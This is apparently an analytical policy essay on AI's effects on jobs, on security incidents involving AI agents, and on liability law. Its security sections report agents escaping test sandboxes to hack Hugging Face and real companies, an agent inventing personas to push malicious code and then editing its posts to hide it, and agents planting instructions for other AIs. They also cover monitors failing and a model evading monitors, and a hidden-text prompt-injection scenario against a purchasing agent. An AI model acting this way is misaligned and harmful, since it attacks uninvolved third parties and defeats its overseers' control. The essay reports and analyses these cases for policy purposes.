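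Other American data are mixed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes one study in which unemployment rose less in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, and another in which job adverts for exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT came out. The payments company Ramp found that firms grew their workforce by 10.2% in the two years after adopting AI, according to Semafor's *Debatable*, but this may be because growing firms are more likely to buy AI.

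### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a nonprofit that prepares workers for AI. It estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 growth trend had continued, with about 31.9 million instead of about 33.4 million. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

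The fall of 700,000 was observed, but the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued. The researchers call AI a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The end of a boom can explain a return to the trend more easily than a drop below it, but other changes, such as an ageing population, could have flattened the trend without AI. The report's evidence on AI is modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed.

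Since then, white-collar hiring has picked up. *Where Are the Jobs?* (Richter, 2026) reports that professional and business services, the largest white-collar category, added 197,000 jobs in the year to November 2026. The smaller information sector lost 109,000, though many of its workers moved to similar work at sites classified under another industry. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services led a jump in vacancies in October. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (Revelio Labs, 2026) found that the gap in job adverts between the occupations most and least exposed to AI narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September.

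These figures are noisy, span only a few months and combine workers of all ages. Still, agents improved faster in 2026 than in any earlier year, and employment in the largest office category rose. Anyone who argues that better agents are already destroying white-collar work in general has to explain that rise.

### Agents or chatbots?

None of these studies measures the use of agents. The Danish surveys covered chatbots, and the exposure scores describe what a language model could do, regardless of how people use it. ADP removes firms' names from its records, so nobody can match its payrolls to a list of companies that run agents.

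The nearest substitute is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' distinction between automation and complementary use, which comes from Anthropic's classification of real conversations with its model Claude. In automation, the user hands the task to the model, while in complementary use they work on it together. Occupations with more automation lost young workers, about 10% for each additional standard deviation of automation. Complementary use had no clear effect on young workers' employment and was associated with slightly higher employment for people over 40.

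Agents are a form of automation, but so is having a chatbot write a whole report and pasting it into an email. Later releases of the Anthropic data also cover companies that connect their own software to Claude, which probably brings in more agents. With those releases, the effect on young workers is slightly smaller, at about 8%. So there is no sign yet that agents are worse for young workers than chatbots are, although the comparison is rough.

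Timing is a better clue to the cause. Fifteen of the gap's 19 points had appeared by July 2025, a month before OpenAI released GPT-5 and well before most firms could have used agents for much, so chatbots, or something other than AI, must account for most of the gap. Agents might account for some of the four points added since then.

For jobs, then, the strict form of premise B1, that *agents* in use now create problems for workers, remains unproven. The evidence better supports a looser version, that young people are finding it harder to enter office careers and that AI of some kind is plausibly part of the reason.

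### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement that goes well beyond these findings. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. The signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates and, according to Lichtenberg (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, and Axios reports that they ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

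The text is four sentences long and includes no named programme or budget. It opens with the prediction that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing large-scale job losses as well as big gains in living standards. The last sentence, which MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes in full, is a call for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would make it complement people.

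The statement is mostly about the future, though people often cite it as proof that AI is already harming workers. Brynjolfsson organised it, and a month later he and his coauthors reported no widespread displacement. He can hold both views because the statement concerns what AI may do by 2036. Its use of "may" and "could" also makes it closer to Argument C than to Argument A. Korinek compared the situation to "driving in the fog", which is more a reason for caution than a prediction of harm.

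Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists on the question. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). A statement that people as far apart as Krugman and Cowen can sign looks like the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas recommended. Its weakness, common to such agreements, is that the signatories would probably disagree once someone proposed an actual bill.

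### Should governments wait for displacement?

The case for waiting is that unemployment is low and new technology spreads slowly. Companies have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and deal with mistakes before they can replace workers. In Denmark, for example, pay had still not changed after most employers exposed to AI had adopted chatbots. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a wider view of AI policy on this slow diffusion. If the effects arrive over decades, governments will see them coming and can design programmes for the people who lose out. A programme designed today might target the wrong workers, for example by preparing truck drivers when accountants turn out to be the ones affected.

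The reply is that by the time the harm shows up in the statistics, it will be too late to start building. Three kinds of programme come up most often:

- Unemployment insurance pays people part of their old wage while they look for work. In the US each state runs its own system, so a change in who qualifies or how much they get can need new state laws and new software.
- Retraining needs courses, teachers and employers who trust the certificate. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate.
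- Portable benefits are pensions, health cover and similar entitlements that stay with a worker who changes employer. Where employers provide them, making them portable means rewriting tax rules and existing plans.

Even measuring AI's effect on jobs takes time. The ONS's new hiring data came out 17 months after the plan for them was published in June 2025, and they still can't be used to isolate the effect of AI.

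Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who runs RAISE US, argues for preparing early without predicting mass unemployment. She expects AI to eventually create more jobs than it destroys, but worries about the people who lose out in the meantime. Asked whether there was time to prepare, she told Semafor that companies will need a while to reorganise around AI, so "I think we have a bit of time" (*Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*). She sees this slow adoption as a reason to start now, though others cite it as a reason to wait.

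The choice between them depends on how fast job losses would come. If a retraining system takes four years to build and displacement spreads over twenty, a government that starts at the first clear sign will miss the first workers displaced but help most of the rest. If displacement spreads over three years, it will help almost nobody. The argument for building large safety nets ahead of time therefore depends on a real chance of fast displacement, which nothing in the present data shows. The argument requires a forecast of how fast displacement will spread, but not a date for AGI.

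Those who want to wait are relying on the wrong measure. The unemployment rate has stayed low partly because firms are neither hiring much nor firing much. Marketplace reports that more than one in four unemployed Americans had been looking for work for at least six months, the highest share since 2021. The Canadian bank RBC points out in *Frozen job ladder* that the slowdown in entry-level hiring does not appear in jobless claims or other statistics on job losses. A government that waits for those statistics to rise could act too late to help several years of school and university leavers.

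The same fact counts against the usual remedy, unemployment insurance, which is for people who have lost a job. A 23-year-old whom no firm has hired usually doesn't qualify, so more generous insurance would do little about the one problem the payroll data show.

### A programme with a trigger

Legislators could avoid the dispute by passing a law now that pays benefits only if an indicator crosses a set level. Officials could then write the rules and build the software early, which costs fairly little, and taxpayers would fund the benefits only if they are needed.

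A state could offer employers $8,000 for each person under 26 they hire into an exposed occupation, but only while two conditions hold. The 19% measure, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* could supply, must be at least 14%, and employment of young people in exposed jobs must be at least 5% lower than in November 2022. The second condition is necessary because the first is relative. If the number of exposed jobs stayed the same while other jobs grew by 20%, the gap would reach 17%.

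The June 2026 figures, a gap of 19% and a fall of 11%, are enough to start the programme, whereas one tied to an unemployment rate of, say, 5.5% would not have started yet.

The choice of indicator could determine whether the state pays. Earlier versions of the Stanford study led with a regression estimate, which was 13% on the July 2025 data. The simpler measure that the economists now prefer gives 15% for the same data. With a threshold of 14%, switching from the old method to the new one would have opened the programme without any change in the labour market. If the law had relied on the American Community Survey, which showed a gap of about 2 points by 2024, the state would probably not have paid. The payroll data also belong to a private company, which could stop sharing them. A state that wanted a trigger would do better with public records like the new British ones.

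The scheme could also waste money on hires that employers would have made anyway. If employers claim for 50,000 hires, the bill is $400 million. If four-fifths of those hires would have happened without the scheme, the state has paid $40,000 for each of the 10,000 extra jobs, and might have done better to pay young people directly for a year of public service. States could run small trials to estimate that fraction before committing to the full scheme.

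The trigger for the hiring credit does not have to depend on whether AI is keeping young people out of office jobs. If the cause is high interest rates or remote work, they still need a first job, and the credit helps them in the same way.

### What the evidence can carry

Present evidence supports some labour policies, while others still depend on a forecast. Measures that help young people into work belong to the first group, because they are worth trying whatever has kept young people out. The evidence justifies paid placements, apprenticeships in occupations exposed to AI and trial hiring credits, on a scale that governments can reverse. It also justifies collecting better data, especially records that link hiring to firms' use of AI and distinguish agents from chatbots.

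Some of this has begun. AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reports that RAISE US has raised more than $500 million and is starting with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its backers include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so some of the money comes from companies with an interest in how the public sees AI and jobs. According to SAN's *Can Big Tech’s biggest AI disruptors ease the disruption?*, the pilots include a longer "service year" for new graduates, a job-matching platform and early tests of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job instead of leaving the workforce. The service year fits the present evidence best. Wage insurance is for people who have already lost a better-paid job, and a small test is a cheap way to find out whether it works before many people need it.

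The case for portable benefits and better-run unemployment insurance doesn't depend on AI, because people change and lose jobs for many reasons. AI makes that case somewhat more urgent, but the evidence so far gives someone who rejected it in 2019 no strong new reason to accept it.

The case for larger plans depends on a forecast. The Boston Consulting Group estimated in April that as many as 25 million US jobs could disappear within five years. If that is right, a large, permanent expansion of income support would be sensible and four small pilots would be far too little. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. His plan assumes that the gains will be large and that ordinary hiring will fall short. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to give the public a direct stake in major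 AI companies makes most sense if those companies end up with much of the income that workers now earn.

A tax on firms that replace staff with AI would be hard to administer even if the forecast came true, because officials would have to show which jobs AI had replaced. Neither ADP's records nor the ONS's can yet show this for a single firm.

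## Do security incidents involving AI agents already call for new rules?

Argument B has firmer evidence in security than in employment, where the effect of AI has to be separated from that of interest rates. Since September 2025, AI agents have broken into the systems of real organisations, and investigators have published the dates, the models involved and much of the damage. The main weakness of this evidence is that most of it comes from the companies whose models did the damage, since they hold the logs and decide how much to release.

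### Why agents change the security problem

An AI agent can act before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until someone follows it. To do useful work, an agent needs credentials such as passwords and access keys, and its mistakes can affect everything those credentials open. It also reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers. The language model receives these as text, just as it receives its owner's instructions, so it can mistake a sentence in a stranger's email for an instruction.

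Agents also work for long periods without anyone watching. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran code on another company's servers, and eight days passed before an alert led OpenAI to investigate, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Harm can come about by three routes:

- Misuse: a person directs an agent to do something harmful.
- Hijacking: an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them using its owner's credentials. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
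- Unrequested action: an agent with a legitimate task harms somebody in the course of it, though no person asked for that.

Each kind of incident needs its own remedy. Checking customers' identities might stop a spy from renting an agent, but it wouldn't prevent an incident that arises when an honest user gives an agent a hard problem.

### Misuse: the espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service, which it disclosed two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. *AI misuse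 fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the attackers breached a small number of the targets.

The attribution and the 80–90% figure both come from Anthropic. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes that the company attributed the campaign to China "with high confidence", but outsiders cannot check that without its records. The percentage measures Claude's share of the work, not how much it added to what the attackers could do. A state intelligence service might have breached the same organisations without AI by using more people. Even so, a smaller group can carry out an attack that needs only a fifth of the usual labour.

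### Hijacking: a thinner record

None of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in summer 2026 began with an outsider hijacking an agent, but they contain signs that this could happen. During one of AISI's tests, an agent tried to leave malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

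OpenAI's investigation found that an agent had followed an order from another agent that had no authority to give it. The first agent had noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. The other agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. An outsider who could post the same message might well have succeeded too. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its newer model GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to planted instructions than its predecessor.

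### Unrequested action: the incidents of 2026

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests of hacking ability. In such a test, an agent has to break into a practice system, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and one another. They began looking for answers on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. No person directed the break-in. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in four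 days later.

The agents gained nothing from this on the test. Most already had the right flag, but they had read online that the grader also checked how a contestant found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know what those signs meant.

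OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins, all during tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the companies.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
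- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

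AISI's incident came to light on 28 July. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

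### What investigators still disagree about

The hardest question is whether the models treated their targets as real. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had changed its view after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found that the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because that model continued in most reruns.

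AISI's follow-up supports the same conclusion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the attack rate did not fall when AISI edited the model's notes to identify the target as a real person unconnected to the test.

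Newer models did better, though it is unclear why. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. If the newer models did better because they were aware of being tested, simulated tests overstate how safe they are.

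Commentators disagree about whether to blame the models' alignment or the companies' poor containment. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, thezvi thinks alignment is the failure that matters most, because a model fails the test when it attacks what it should know is a real target, whether or not the attack succeeds. The distinction matters little for a rule about tests, since either better alignment or better containment would have protected Hugging Face. It matters more for agents in everyday use, which need internet access to do their jobs.

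### How developers rate their own models

Developers have restricted access to some of their own models because of what those models can do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. AISI's tests support this caution. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The takeover would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

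By June, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that general release would need safeguards that, as far as the company knew, no AI developer had yet built. Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorised outsiders used the model despite the restrictions on access.

OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release when it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September, the first time it had given any model that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model earns the rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

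Both companies have an interest in making their models sound powerful, and Tom's Hardware accuses Anthropic of deliberate fearmongering for attention. The independent developer Simon Willison disagrees and finds the risk credible in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). thezvi reports that many people also took the July incidents for a marketing stunt. That seems unlikely, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, and a government institute caught Mythos 5 attacking strangers in the institute's own test. OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, which would be an expensive step to take for publicity.

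A real weakness of the ratings is that the company being rated controls them. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the assessment, decided that its safeguards were good enough and released Astra to the public two days later. The company may have been right each time, but no outside body had to agree with its decisions.

### "These were tests with the safeguards off"

The strongest objection is that these incidents are weak evidence about AI as people use it. All the 2026 incidents above took place in tests where the developer or AISI had switched off protections the product normally has. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions cut its model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

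The measured rates of misbehaviour don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because in every run the agent was told to hack something. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The set-ups were too different for the two rates to be compared. The case for strict rules on agents that do everyday tasks, such as booking meetings, needs other evidence.

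But the objection doesn't apply to the espionage campaign, in which the attackers used a commercial product. Even the tests hurt Hugging Face and the companies that Claude attacked, none of which had agreed to take part. Developers regularly run such tests before they release a model, so a rule on how to contain them would govern an existing activity.

Not every developer will use strong safeguards either. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that those companies could release the models without protections against misuse.

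The safeguards also have gaps. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, on the transcripts of its incidents. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, since its written reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

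### "Computer crime is already illegal"

This objection is largely right about the espionage campaign. Breaking into a bank's computers is a crime whether or not the intruder uses an AI agent, so a new offence would add little. The existing law is hard to enforce, however, because a state-sponsored group abroad is unlikely to face trial.

It is weaker for the July incidents, where no one intended a break-in. Criminal law mostly deters people who know what they are doing, and the engineers who started these tests did not expect them to reach a stranger's servers. Who should be liable for an agent's acts is a separate question, but even a clear answer could be applied only after someone had noticed the harm.

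People often did not notice these incidents. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic managed to contact in July had detected the intrusion. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until Anthropic found it while collecting transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. The useful rules for these cases are those that apply before or soon after an accident and require developers to contain dangerous tests, monitor them as they run and tell the people affected.

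### "Defenders have the same tools"

These models have helped defenders a great deal. Within two months, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed hundreds in its own software. Hugging Face used open-source AI models to contain and reconstruct the attack on it, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). These benefits are a good argument against withholding capable models from everyone. Tight safeguards also hinder defenders, and OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work.

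Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends largely on how quickly flaws are fixed after they are found. Anthropic reports that AI has made flaws much easier to find, and that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing them. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. A large software company may repair its product in days, but a small hospital that uses it may take months to install the update.

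The Claude incidents also suggest that many victims have more basic problems than unknown flaws. Claude got into the companies' systems through well-known weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login. A powerful model that can find these weaknesses will protect a company only if someone runs it on the company's systems and then makes the repairs.

### Does any of this depend on AGI?

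Any argument for new rules based on these incidents does not depend on AGI being near, because the models involved cannot do most economically valuable work. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they were failing at their assigned tasks. An agent that is unreliable at office work can still guess a weak password and try it on thousands of companies. The research model in Anthropic's third incident scanned about 9,000 targets.

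Security rules can therefore be based on demonstrated capabilities instead of forecasts. A law might apply to any model that independent tests show can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Its developer would have to contain it, report incidents and show that its safeguards work before general release. Such a law would cover Astra but not weaker models even if progress stopped tomorrow, and it would already be in force if AGI came in 2028.

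Governments have used a crude version of this. In June 2026, the US imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, forcing Anthropic to suspend access. The US lifted the controls by the end of the month. The two models already existed, so officials did not need to settle when AGI would arrive.

However, demonstrated capability can be hard to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known flaws, and OpenAI then had to build a new version of the test from more recent flaws in case the model had been trained on the answers. Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

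Laws written in response to a demonstration may also come too late. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every six months. If that pace continued, a legislature that took two years to respond would be regulating models with sixteen times the cyber capability of the one demonstrated. Lawmakers would do better to set the threshold before most models reach it. This requires only a modest forecast that other models will gain abilities the best models already have. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away can accept that forecast, and it can be checked within a year or so, unlike a forecast of AGI.

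The AGI premise matters more to people who see the incidents as early signs of something much worse. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face case a "warning shot" and says that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its incidents and no goals beyond the assigned task. Someone who wants to halt AI development on this evidence has to argue that such behaviour will soon become much more dangerous, and that argument relies on A1 and A2.

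### What the cases justify

These incidents support a reporting rule more directly than any other. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and identified its first three incidents within another day. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that OpenAI then disclosed that Irregular had made the same mistake with OpenAI's models, which had hacked a real target. One company's disclosure thus helped others find break-ins that the victims had missed. A reporting rule should also cover failed attempts, because a rule limited to proven damage would have excluded AISI's case, one of the most informative so far.

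Reports help only if people act on them. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The test gave them open internet access and had no monitoring designed to work in real time. AISI admits that, as models improved, it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access.

The cases also support spending to protect weak targets. In AISI's test, one cautious maintainer kept Mythos 5 out of a publicly used piece of software, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Governments could pay for security reviews of widely used open-source projects, and help small hospitals and local councils install updates and replace weak passwords. These measures protect against misuse, hijacking and unrequested action, and against human hackers. The incidents don't show how far such resilience can replace nonproliferation,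 meaning limits on who may build or use the most capable models.

Testing before release also has good support, provided that someone other than the developer does some of it. Anthropic's own pre-release checks did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. AISI can test models only through voluntary agreements with the companies, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI the successor, Mythos 5.1, before release. A law could require companies to give AISI access. It is harder to decide whether the tester should also be able to block a release, because justifying that power would require evidence about how models behave in ordinary use, which tests with the safeguards off do not provide. Any such law should also set containment standards for testers, including government ones, because AISI's test put the public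 at risk.

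## Can existing law and institutions handle AI agents?

An AI agent can cause a loss in the course of ordinary work by ordering the wrong goods, accepting bad terms or paying the wrong person. Criminal law has little to do with such mistakes, so private law and industry regulators determine whether anyone is held responsible. Premise B2, that present rules do not handle the problems agents create, is only partly right about these mistakes. Existing law can usually assign liability for the loss, but it does much less to make the people who could have prevented the mistake take precautions.

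### Knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues examined UK rules on online content, data protection and financial services, as well as the EU AI Act. All of these rules are based on the assumption that a firm's staff can foresee and control what happens. Holding a firm responsible is fair only if the same people have both the knowledge and the control, and agents make that less likely.

An agent's actions are harder to foresee because the agent picks its own method. Employers have a similar problem with staff, but Reed and colleagues think agents are less predictable than employees. An agent can mistake a correlation for a cause, and it may accept risks its user never would. If someone later asks why it acted, the language model produces a plausible explanation that may be unrelated to the real cause.

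Control over an AI agent is spread across several companies. A developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product, and a user applies the product to a task. The developer knows how the model tends to fail and the user knows what it is being used for, but neither knows both. The deployer adapts the model to the setting where harm could occur, but is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Companies keep some of what they know confidential, and some risks appear only when the parts of the system interact, so nobody knows about them beforehand.

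Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. For example, an agent that places orders overnight has finished before the purchasing manager gets to work. Rohde (2026) argues in *Delegation Without Living Governance* that rules written in advance and investigations held afterwards both assume that people can keep pace with the system they oversee.

Microsoft funded the work by Reed and colleagues. They mainly recommend extending the regulations that cover AI suppliers' customers to the suppliers themselves. That would hardly suit Microsoft, so the funding gives little reason to doubt them.

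### Four stages of governance

All the regimes in the study rely on the regulated organisation to manage its own technology in four stages. If a chain of dental practices used an agent to buy its supplies, the stages would look like this:

- Identify the risks. The chain can guess that the agent might overspend. It probably can't find out how often a misleading web page fools the underlying model, even if the developer has measured this.
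- Put safeguards in place. A spending cap is easy once somebody thinks of it, but safeguards against behaviour that nobody has foreseen are guesswork. The UK regulators in the study had not yet issued guidance on agents.
- Monitor for failures. Somebody has to see what the agent is doing, understand it and have the authority to stop it.
- Correct what went wrong. The same request may produce different behaviour next time, so fixing one failure reveals little about the next. Reed and colleagues describe methods for correcting agents as still a research topic.

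The third stage creates a perverse incentive, because firms that monitor less closely are safer from punishment unless the law requires them to keep detailed logs. A firm with such logs can no longer claim that it didn't know about a problem, and monitoring required by one regulator can produce the evidence for another regulator's fine.

### A purchasing agent signs a bad contract

Suppose a dental chain tells its AI agent to buy a year's supply of gloves for up to £20,000. The chain bought the agent from a software company, and the agent runs on a large developer's model. One supplier's website contains a line of white text on a white background, stating that the buyer has already approved the three-year premium plan. The agent reads the line and accepts the plan, which costs £90,000 and cannot be cancelled. The same gloves would cost £50,000 elsewhere, so the chain has overpaid by £40,000.

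The legal position depends on who wrote the hidden line, which may have been the supplier or an intruder who tampered with the supplier's site. The details also vary between countries, and what follows outlines the common-law position.

**Agency law.** In law, an agent is a person who can make commitments on behalf of someone else, the principal. Software is not a person, so agency law applies only by analogy. By that analogy, the AI agent exceeded its actual authority, which stopped at £20,000. The chain might still have to honour the deal because of apparent authority, which arises when a principal's own conduct leads the other side to think the agent has permission. Giving the software a company account and a payment card might be enough. A supplier could rely on this unless it had forged the approval. The analogy fails when somebody wants to recover money from the agent, because a human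 agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the other side, but software has no money and nobody can sue it.

**Contract law.** Courts decide whether parties have agreed by how each party's conduct would look to a reasonable person, and they have long accepted contracts that software makes with no human watching. If the supplier wrote the hidden line, the chain can probably escape the contract, because a party who causes or knows about a mistake cannot usually profit from it. The UN's model law on automated contracting would probably give the same result. Reed and colleagues describe it as making the user responsible for what the system agrees to, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

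If an intruder wrote the line, the chain probably has to pay. Its best argument would be that the supplier should have queried a £90,000 order from a new customer whose software accepted the terms within seconds. Whether the chain has a contract claim against the software company depends on the terms of sale, and Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making promises about behaviour they can't predict.

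Under product liability law, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. These rules mostly cover injury and damaged property, and the chain has only lost money, so its claim would probably fail at once. It is also unclear whether software counts as a product, and whether an agent is defective if it acts on a planted line that would mislead every other agent on the market.

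Legislators are starting to settle the first of these questions. In the US, the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Senator Josh Hawley's office. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill, introduced in September 2025, as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates only individuals, so a company like the dental chain could not claim under it.

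To prove **negligence**, the chain would have to show that the software company owed it a duty of care and caused the loss by failing to guard against a foreseeable harm. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. Planted instructions are easier to foresee, because security researchers have warned about them for years. A court might well think it careless to sell a purchasing agent without a spending limit enforced by ordinary code outside the language model.

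Even so, common-law courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and the software company has probably limited its liability by contract. The company would also point out that the chain could have set a spending limit on the payment card. The developer is even harder to hold liable, because it knew that planted text could fool the model but not that anyone would let the model buy gloves.

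So the chain probably avoids the loss if the supplier cheated, and otherwise probably bears it. To prove the supplier cheated, the chain needs a record of what the page contained when the agent read it. If nobody kept one and the hidden line has since disappeared, a court may be unable to tell that anything misled the agent.

This is less of an "accountability gap" than some legal scholars suggest, because existing law determines who pays in both versions. But in the second version the chain pays, even though it knew the least about how easily the model could be fooled. A large hospital group could push suppliers to build safer agents by demanding a guarantee or taking its business elsewhere, but a chain of six dental practices has little such leverage.

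### "The courts will adapt"

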